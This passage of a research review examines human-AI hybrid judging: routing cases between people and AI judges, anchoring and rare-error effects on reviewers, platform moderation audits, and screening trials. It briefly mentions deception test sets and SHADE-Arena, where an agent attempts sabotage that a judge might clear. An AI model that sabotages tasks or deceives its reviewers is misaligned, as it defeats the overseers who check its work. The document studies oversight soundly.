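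A coin toss would have got about eight of the 17 right, so ordinary mistakes alone don't explain the method's result. The AI asked reviewers about the topic of the conversation instead of the question the overseer needed answered, so they could have answered every question correctly and still missed the deception.

### Why fact-checking went better

In the fact-checking experiment, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the deferred sentences. In this wider test, however, people's majority answer was right on 35.2% of the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, compared with 37.7% for the AI, so sending all of these questions to people would have slightly reduced overall accuracy.

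The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Xu and colleagues wanted to study oversight of systems more capable than their reviewers, so they looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people. This limited what people could add. On FACTS Search, the set most like the earlier fact-checking task, the hybrid gained 1.7 points, almost the same as the 1.6-point gain in that experiment. The gain amounts to only three questions, but it suggests that the earlier result may hold for factual questions without extending to puzzles or graduate-level chemistry.

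The reviewers also had less chance to become good at any one task. They answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, across very different subjects. Reviewers in the earlier experiment spent nearly five minutes on each sentence and had only one task to practise.

Unlike the fact-checking study, Xu and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another, which is a stricter test.

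The study is a poor guide to what hybrids could achieve now. GPT-5-mini is far behind the leading models of late 2026, which make fewer errors for people to correct and may make different ones. Its training data may also have included some of the public test questions. The reviewers were not experts, and a chemist might well beat an AI on chemistry questions that most people get wrong. Apart from the deception sets, the experiment mostly tested answering questions, whereas human reviewers in a training pipeline judge answers that an AI has written.

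### Sampura Research

Rishub Jain, who led the project, left Google DeepMind in 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with about $11 million in grants and pledges. It plans to focus on building better judges for its first six months. It defines judges as people, AI systems or hybrids that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and aligned, and it wants AI companies to eventually use them in training, evaluation and monitoring. Deccan Chronicle describes the plan as a kind of pushback against companies that use AI to oversee AI.

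Sampura's founders argue that researchers have neglected human strengths. Studies of AI oversight often replace human judges with language models because the models are cheaper and faster, and because many researchers expect the human role to shrink. The founders expect people to remain better than AI at some things for many years, and see trusted human reviewers as a layer of defence whose mistakes differ from AI's.

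Jain's earlier argument that people are by definition the authority on human values also supports the plan. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues accept that people can misjudge their own values, for example under time pressure, so people in this role need to judge carefully rather than label quickly.

### A second test with newer models

Shi and colleagues, at Sampura and elsewhere, then tested the approach on 3,957 safety-related items, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the AI judges. A majority vote of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Perfect routing would have scored 78.0%. This ceiling is partly a result of how the researchers chose the items, because they looked for tasks that both people and models often got wrong.

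People did make different mistakes from the models. Their errors correlated with each model's at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Perfect routing between people and one of the models would also have been more accurate than perfect routing between the two models. These results support Sampura's case for human judgement, but random human mistakes would also lower the correlation without helping an overseer.

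The routing rules again captured little of the possible gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the test results, the hybrid averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI alone. Some combinations did help. One simple rule compared how consistent people were across three votes with how consistent Sonnet was across five runs, and chose the more consistent side. It beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points overall and by 4.6 points on factual questions.

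Under that rule, however, a unanimous AI verdict always stood, because ties went to the AI. On the task of deciding whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, Sonnet's unanimous verdicts overrode 39 correct human ones. Reviewers could recognise these confident errors but could not correct them under the routing rule.

Shi and colleagues also turned the patterns from the earlier study into written routing rules and gave them to another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer. On average, routing with these rules did no better than using the AI alone. It improved results on one deception set but worsened them on a set of questions about different cultures, so the patterns did not carry over reliably to new tasks.

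Assistance did more harm this time. On items Sonnet had got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing three suggestions from Sonnet. On items Gemini had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with an improved method for splitting up questions, which asked the AI to explain how each smaller question related to the overall goal. But on the cultural questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the answers, so reviewers mostly checked its work. The researchers cannot show that they assigned participants to the different kinds of help at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of these drops.

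### Objections to Sampura's plan

Sampura plans to compare judges on a public leaderboard and use the results to improve them. One reader of its announcement asked who would decide the correct verdicts on subjects where reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions. If a small group of annotators decides, a higher score might only mean that a judge agrees more closely with that group.

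The same reader asked how Sampura would avoid optimising for a faulty measure. A judge trained to match the SHADE-Arena labels, for example, could learn to clear an agent whose sabotage attempt had failed. Sampura's founders acknowledge that even a perfect judge can enforce a bad specification, and they plan to work on specifications later. Until then, they will have to check the labels as carefully as they check the judges.

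Another concern is that better judges could make AI more capable faster, as well as safer. Sampura's methods are meant to work on ordinary capability tests too, and the reader doubted that this was compatible with its aim of helping safety more than capabilities. The two goals are in tension because a judge that is better at finding mistakes in code also provides a better training signal for coding. Supporters could still argue that improving both together is worthwhile, but this is a weaker claim than Sampura's.

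In the AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West, co-director of the policy research centre, argues that the industry already relies too much on general tests. She compares AI to medicine, where regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient instead of declaring it safe in general. Sampura's own results give her objection some support. People's advantage over the AI varied greatly from task to task, so a developer would need to test a hybrid judge on the work it will do.

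## Experiments on how people judge cases a machine has selected

A reviewer's accuracy on an item may depend on what they know about the AI's verdict and on what else is in the queue. The theory of deferral treats that accuracy as a fixed number that a developer can measure in advance. If it isn't fixed, tests of people working alone on ordinary items won't predict how well they do in a hybrid pipeline.

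### Telling reviewers that the AI deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption before language models became common judges. The study used an AI that sorted wildlife-camera photographs into those with an animal and those without. 198 people each judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Each photograph came with one of four messages.

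| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from reported averages. Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points, although every photograph in the test had been deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image, but they did not record how long people took.

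Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right, so a correct prediction had fewer errors to fix. If those two effects held at other AI accuracy rates, showing the prediction would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right on more than about 63% of deferred items.

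Deferral messages can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with breathing failure, who could have any combination of three conditions. An AI estimated the likelihood of each condition. For one group of clinicians, it withheld its wrong estimates, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you".

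For conditions where the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the estimate and 55% when the AI deferred. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the change in the kind of error was statistically significant. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without AI and 42% when it deferred, while unnecessary treatments hardly changed. They may have taken the missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which the AI gave an estimate.

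Part of that rise might come from the order of the cases, because every clinician started with the patients they treated without AI. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in the group that saw the wrong estimates. Even so, neither experiment supports treating human accuracy as fixed. The shifts are large compared with people's 10.8-point lead over the AI, which made the fact-checking hybrid worthwhile.

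### When people and AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

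Combining people and AI did better than people alone when people were the better judges (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews by the same researchers, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

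In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of showing reviewers the AI's verdict than about the effects of dividing cases between people and AI.

The same team updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that included the AI working alone, combinations again did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks, was associated with better results. This is mildly encouraging for hybrid pipelines, but the experiments that divided the work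 may have differed in other ways too.

### Anchoring on a verdict

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it with 410 annotators, who marked which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccines, either alone or after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

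Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When people saw the suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions did not save time, although annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

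These labels would be a poor check on the AI judge. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since a suggestion can help a reader notice a theme they had overlooked. But the second score does not measure how well GPT-4 matches independent human judgement.

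The design of the review form also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

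People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, and a bonus for the most accurate annotators made no difference. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't tell how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring and how many to the difficulty of the task.

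### Missing rare errors

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which miss rates quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

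*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects training data. It first reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

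The bias then passed into AI models. In a second experiment, run on a commercial labelling platform, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Combining nine people's yes-or-no labels still missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

In a hybrid pipeline, this is a bigger danger in random audits than in reviews of deferred items, where errors are usually common. Suppose 3% of accepted verdicts are wrong, and auditors miss half of those errors and raise no false alarms. They will report an error rate of about 1.5%, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. But the evidence comes from images, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for people reading chatbot answers.

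Rarity can also change what people count as an error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories, and one category gradually became rarer. People who got no feedback began to include borderline cases in that category, while those told after each answer whether they were right became stricter. In search tasks, withholding feedback mostly weakened the tendency to miss targets. Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right might therefore start calling more borderline cases errors as an AI judge improves, which would hide some of the improvement.

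### A queue of hard cases

Routing rules can also give reviewers an unusual mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

They then showed 226 people 150 galaxy images that a model had deferred, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. In the other groups, 90% of the images were of one kind. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% to 66% in the others.

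People made the extra errors on the common kind of galaxy, the opposite of what happens in searches for rare targets. They identified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most of the queue was smooth, 72% when the queue was balanced and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. After a long run of identical answers, people with a lopsided queue were more likely to switch to a wrong one. Pesenti and colleagues compare these people to students who distrust a multiple-choice test when the answer is "B" five times in a row.

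A developer therefore can't assume that a lopsided queue will push errors in a particular direction. In the galaxy task, people received no feedback and did not know the proportions. The students looking for cancerous cells also received no feedback during the main task, but they had been told how rare the cells were.

There is less evidence on speed and fatigue. Accuracy in the galaxy task did not decline over 150 images, but that is much less than a day's work. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). However, Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied handling deferred items than randomly chosen ones. People searching for rare targets tend to answer "absent" too quickly, which suggests that dull cases may be a greater risk to careful work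 than hard cases.

### Which changes to the queue help?

Experiments directly support hiding the AI's verdict. Hiding it improved accuracy on the wildlife photographs and kept the labels of community conversations independent of GPT-4. In the fact-checking experiment, reviewers relied too heavily on the AI mainly when they saw its judgements. However, the clinicians' results suggest that developers should test the wording of any deferral message.

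Hiding verdicts may also slow reviewers down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label the emotions in short texts when they could not see a language model's labels, and their agreement fell only slightly. The team went back to showing the labels. The slightly higher agreement with labels visible is a weak reason to show them, because anchoring on the model's labels also makes people agree.

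Reviewers who give a first judgement before seeing the AI's verdict could form an independent opinion and still use the verdict to catch their own oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order to label what texts reveal about their writers. The language model found some cases people had missed, such as a remark suggesting the writer was vegetarian. But the project did not compare this order with any other, so it shows only that the procedure can work.

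*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) indirectly supports collecting separate judgements. Neuroscientists and language models judged which of two research summaries reported the real results, and a formula combined their answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than people. The method needs a human answer on every item, so it suits audits and small sets of important cases better than a pipeline of a million items.

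Experiments also support mixing in items with known answers, though doing so has side effects. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets with feedback to 250 ordinary trials helped students find more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. Airport scanners similarly project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags.

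In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often known items of that kind appeared. Planted errors in a hybrid pipeline may therefore train reviewers to notice familiar kinds of mistake without helping them find the kinds that the AI judge makes but nobody has identified yet.

Other studies found an increase in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. On the labelling platform, Epping and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases was no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan.

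Researchers can also use known items to correct the labels afterwards. Epping and colleagues asked some people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and used the known images to measure how far off those estimates were. In one example, the group gave a set of cells a 29% to 43% chance of being cancerous, and about three quarters of them were. Adjusting each person's estimates and then the group average cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

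Adding random accepted items to the queue is clearly useful for auditing, but it hasn't been tested as a way to improve reviewers' judgement. Reviewers would see ordinary cases and, if the two kinds were unlabelled, couldn't guess why they had received an item. But errors would also be rarer in the queue. If 30% of deferred verdicts and 3% of accepted ones are wrong, a queue with equal numbers of each contains 16.5% errors. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which is also untested.

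Rotating reviewers has the least support. None of these experiments tested it, and the steady accuracy over 150 galaxy images gives no reason to rotate people within a short session. Frequent rotation could do harm, since the fact-checking reviewers seemed to improve with practice. Becker and colleagues suggest using items with known answers to detect when a person's performance dips and they need a break, which would at least tie rotation to evidence of fatigue.

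## What is known from systems in use

In an experiment, researchers can score every verdict because they already have the correct answers. A company that decides millions of cases doesn't have them, so what can be learned about its errors depends on which cases people check afterwards. Social media platforms provide the largest public record because European law requires them to publish one. They judge users' posts rather than training data, but they divide the work in a similar way, with software deciding most cases and people deciding some of the rest.

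### How much platforms automate

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report regularly on their moderation and to file a record in a public database whenever they restrict a post or an account. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals, according to Drecksler (2026). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Over the same six months, its EU audience grew by 9 million to 189 million (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok continues to add users in EU*).

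In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 had been "confirmed as correct". If the rate was the same in 2026, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals were wrong.

For several other platforms, outsiders cannot establish coverage, the share of cases decided by AI alone, which is the most basic fact about a hybrid pipeline. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' first reports in a standard EU format with 630 million database records from the same platforms. TikTok had marked 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but did not mark any records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation,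 although it often acted almost instantly. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' posts on its own initiative, but the database held only about 170,000 of them.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person. People now mostly measure the results. Typically, experts recheck a random sample of enforcement decisions and the platform reports how many were right.

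This is a random audit of verdicts that no person had seen. But it covers only cases in which the platform acted, so it excludes harmful posts that the software left alone.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The standard reports include three measures of automated moderation. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025.

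| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's system can score 100% on accuracy and still miss almost half of all violations, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would remove 520 of them, leave 480 up and also remove about 22 harmless posts. It would still judge 99.95% of the posts correctly, which rounds to 100%.

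The recall figures probably do not all measure the same thing. Taken literally, YouTube's figures would mean that its software catches between one and two of every thousand violations in users' posts and nearly every violation in ads. TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that its automated systems handled without human review, according to Social Media Today. If TikTok calculates recall that way, it divides by the number of violations it found, so a harmful post that both its software and its staff missed would not affect the score.

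Reported accuracy figures are also hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, and the standard report for the next six months gives 91.8%. The drop is more likely to reflect a change of definition than a tenfold rise in errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA never defines accuracy. They also cite *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's filings, which lists labels as different as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate".

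A platform can measure its accuracy by reviewing a sample of decisions afresh, or by counting every decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed it. TikTok (2023) used the second method for its automated moderation in an early report. This method takes little work because the records already exist, but it lets a platform raise its accuracy figure by granting fewer appeals, even if it keeps making the same mistakes.

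### What appeals can prove

Automated decisions can also reach a person through appeals, where the affected user, not the AI, chooses the case. An error the AI made confidently can then be found if someone complains about it. The DSA gives users the right to complain to the platform, which may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission.

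People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many never appeal at all, so that 30% is not the platforms' error rate. It is poor evidence about the decisions nobody contested, just as a reviewer's overturn rate on deferred items is poor evidence about accepted ones.

Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can still prove something. Each successful appeal is a wrong removal that the platform has admitted, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If few people appeal, the minimum may be far too low, but it cannot be too high for that reason. Write D for the number of automated removals, R for the number later reversed and ε for the share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake, such as posts restored as a gesture of goodwill. Then

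share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D.

In their invented example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If all the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. This conclusion holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or favours, which would leave fewer than 30,000 that corrected real errors. The platform also need not wait for every appeal, because the count would pass 30,000 once about 64% of the eventual reversals had come in.

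The calculation has to use reversals of those same million removals. Counting all reversals in a given month mixes in older cases and can produce a false alarm. The people deciding appeals must also apply the original rules to the original evidence. If a user wins by supplying new context, the first decision may have been reasonable when the software made it.

A platform learns little about how bad its moderation is by checking whether reversals exceed the highest number of wrong removals that its random audit allows. If the true share of wrong removals rose from 2% to 10%, the upper limit from a sound audit would rise too, and reversals would stay below it because they are only some of the wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with a 95% limit, reversals exceed the limit at most 5% of the time, however bad moderation gets. When they do exceed it, the fault probably lies in the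 audit or the record-keeping.

The paper is theoretical and does not test data from any platform. The simpler check also needs a target that the platform set in advance. The DSA requires platforms to disclose how they performed, but not to set such a target.

All these checks judge decisions against the platform's rulebook. The second reviewer normally has the same rules, training and tools as the people who run the audit. If they all misread a rule in the same way as the software, few appeals succeed, the audit finds few errors and the published precision looks high. Appeals can show that the software departed from the platform's view, but an overseer would also want to know whether that view was right.

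### Why harmful posts left up stay hidden

A user whose post is removed gets a notice and has a reason to object. When a harmful post stays up, its author has no cause to complain, so someone else has to see it, recognise that it breaks the rules and report it. The people it harms may never see it, for example if it circulates in a private group that is planning to harass them.

The EU database has hundreds of millions of entries, but it also omits posts that the software examined and accepted, because platforms file a record only when they restrict something.

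Reports from users do set a limit on recall. If a platform rightly removes a million posts, and users' reports lead it to admit that it had missed another 140,000, its recall can be no higher than

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 87.7%.

The true figure is lower if some violations went unreported. The calculation also has to include every way the platform removes such posts. If a separate team removed another million posts that the formula leaves out, the real ceiling would be much higher.

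Somebody has to look at a sample of the posts still on a site to estimate how many harmful ones remain. Meta publishes such an estimate, which it calls prevalence. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it was beginning to use AI to help measure prevalence and that the effects would appear in its next reports. It is also introducing more advanced AI to enforce its rules.

Using AI to measure prevalence could improve the estimate, since an AI can examine far more posts than people can. But if that AI misses the same harmful posts as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimate will be too low. Meta could correct for this by having people label a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's verdicts. The announcement does not explain how the company will divide the work between AI and people.

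### An outside reviewer who cannot see the post

The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent bodies. One is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff judge whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, but the platform may ignore the result. Between April 2025 and March 2026, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which they could examine the content, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). They disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up.

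These cases came from people who still objected after the platform had decided, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often platforms are wrong. They show that the platforms' own checks miss some serious mistakes. In disputes over posts that the platform had left up after users reported them as hate speech, the Centre found in 70% of cases that the post broke the platform's rules.

The Centre could examine the content in fewer than three cases out of ten. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply it, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these were account suspensions. More than 5,000 suspension disputes qualified for review, but the Centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. The platform sometimes said it could not find the post or sent only the text of the user's profile.

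The Centre can view a post that is still online through a link from the person who complained, but only the platform can provide a post it has taken down. The Centre has the expertise and independence that an overseer needs, but in thousands of cases it could not see the content the platform had judged.

### Who decides that a case is new?

Other companies divide the work by stakes instead of by confidence. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) described internal documents about the reviews Meta carries out before it changes its products. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. People had done almost all of this work, and Meta planned to automate up to 90% of it.

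Under the new process, the team building a feature fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. NPR reports that the team itself must verify before launch that it has met those requirements. The people who want to release the product therefore both supply the facts for the decision and check compliance with it.

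Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents that NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta also said that products in the EU would continue to go through a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

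There is a reasonable case for the plan, because many product changes are minor and resemble hundreds of earlier ones, and a reviewer who reads them all has less time for the few dangerous ones. A questionnaire also applies the same standard to every team. But the benefit depends on somebody recognising the dangerous changes before any expert sees them.

Suppose a team wants to suggest new friends to users who often visit the same places. The questionnaire includes a question about whether the feature collects new personal data. The team truthfully answers no, because Meta already holds the location records and friend lists. The system classifies the change as routine and approves it. A privacy expert might have realised that combining these records could reveal who attends the same clinic or support group, a risk that the team had not considered and the questionnaire did not cover.

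A rule that sends only novel cases to people relies on the judgement of whoever wrote the form, whoever fills it in and the system that reads the answers. Bachar and colleagues' moderation system likewise relied on the model to detect unclear rules.

The remedy is to check a sample of the system's approvals, which takes little work compared with reviewing everything. If the system approves 900 of every 1,000 changes, experts could examine a random 50 of those 900, talk to the teams and compare their findings with the questionnaires. They could also have the right to review any project they hear about. Neither NPR's account nor Meta's reply mentions such a check. Both date from 2025, and neither gives the share of reviews the system handles today or the number of its approvals that turned out to be mistakes.

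### What AI developers have documented

AI developers have published much less about their labels than platforms have about their content removals. No public database records each label an AI judge gives during training, and chatbot users cannot appeal these labels because they never see them.

The papers already described provide only partial evidence. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people checked the assistant trained on the AI's harmlessness labels, but not the labels themselves. Checking the assistant can show that training went badly, but it is harder to trace the problem to a particular kind of label.

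The Skywork team had annotators audit a random sample of the labels that its automatic filter had kept. This is the clearest human check on accepted items among the training projects covered here, and it shows that such an audit is practical even for a very large dataset. However, it covers only one dataset at one time.

Researchers check AI judges against human labels more often when the judges score benchmarks, as in *LongDS-Bench* and *SciIntBench*, than when they label training data. Rivals may dispute a published benchmark score, so its makers have a reason to validate the judge. A training label is one of millions and stays inside the company, but errors in training labels can do more harm because the model learns from them.

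### The MASAI trial of breast screening

The evidence from medicine is stronger, because a cancer that screening misses usually becomes apparent later. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify which scans needed both. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

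A radiologist therefore still read every scan, including those the AI rated safest. The AI set the amount of human review each scan received.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard two readings. The main measure was interval cancers, defined as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Some of these are visible on the earlier scan, while others grow afterwards. Random assignment should spread those that grow afterwards evenly between the groups.

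| | With AI | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the AI group, and screening found 29% more cancers, according to ecancer. If each woman would otherwise have had two readings, a 44% cut leaves an average of about 1.1, so most women in the AI group must have had only one.

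ecancer presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. HealthDay (2026) more cautiously calls the AI-supported rate noninferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The caution is justified. The rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance. The rise in the share of cancers that screening found is better supported (p = 0.031), as epocrates reports.

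Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, but there was no matching fall in the cancers that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment that some women did not need. ecancer reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years. This favours the possibility that early detection saves lives, though two years is a short time in which to judge it.

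The trial gave radiologists fewer scans to read and the AI's marks to guide them, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from routing. The marks could have helped radiologists find cancers even if two of them had still read every scan. The marks could also have drawn attention away from unmarked areas, just as suggestions anchored the annotators of community conversations, but the overall result suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

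MASAI is good evidence that an AI can safely decide which cases merit a second human opinion, but it did not test letting the AI clear a scan alone. Its follow-up is just as important, because it covered everyone, whatever the AI's score, and the eventual diagnosis did not depend on the AI or on the radiologist's first reading. Few preference labels have comparable follow-up. If an AI judge prefers a pleasant but misleading answer about medicines, the user may stop taking a tablet and fall ill, and the developer will probably never connect the illness with the label.

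### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law addresses a related problem, in which a person formally makes a decision but a computer's score determines it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* explains that lawyers had long argued over the word "solely". A company might avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the computer's decision.

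The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers chose whether to lend.

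In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. The agency could have refused to explain the score because it made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

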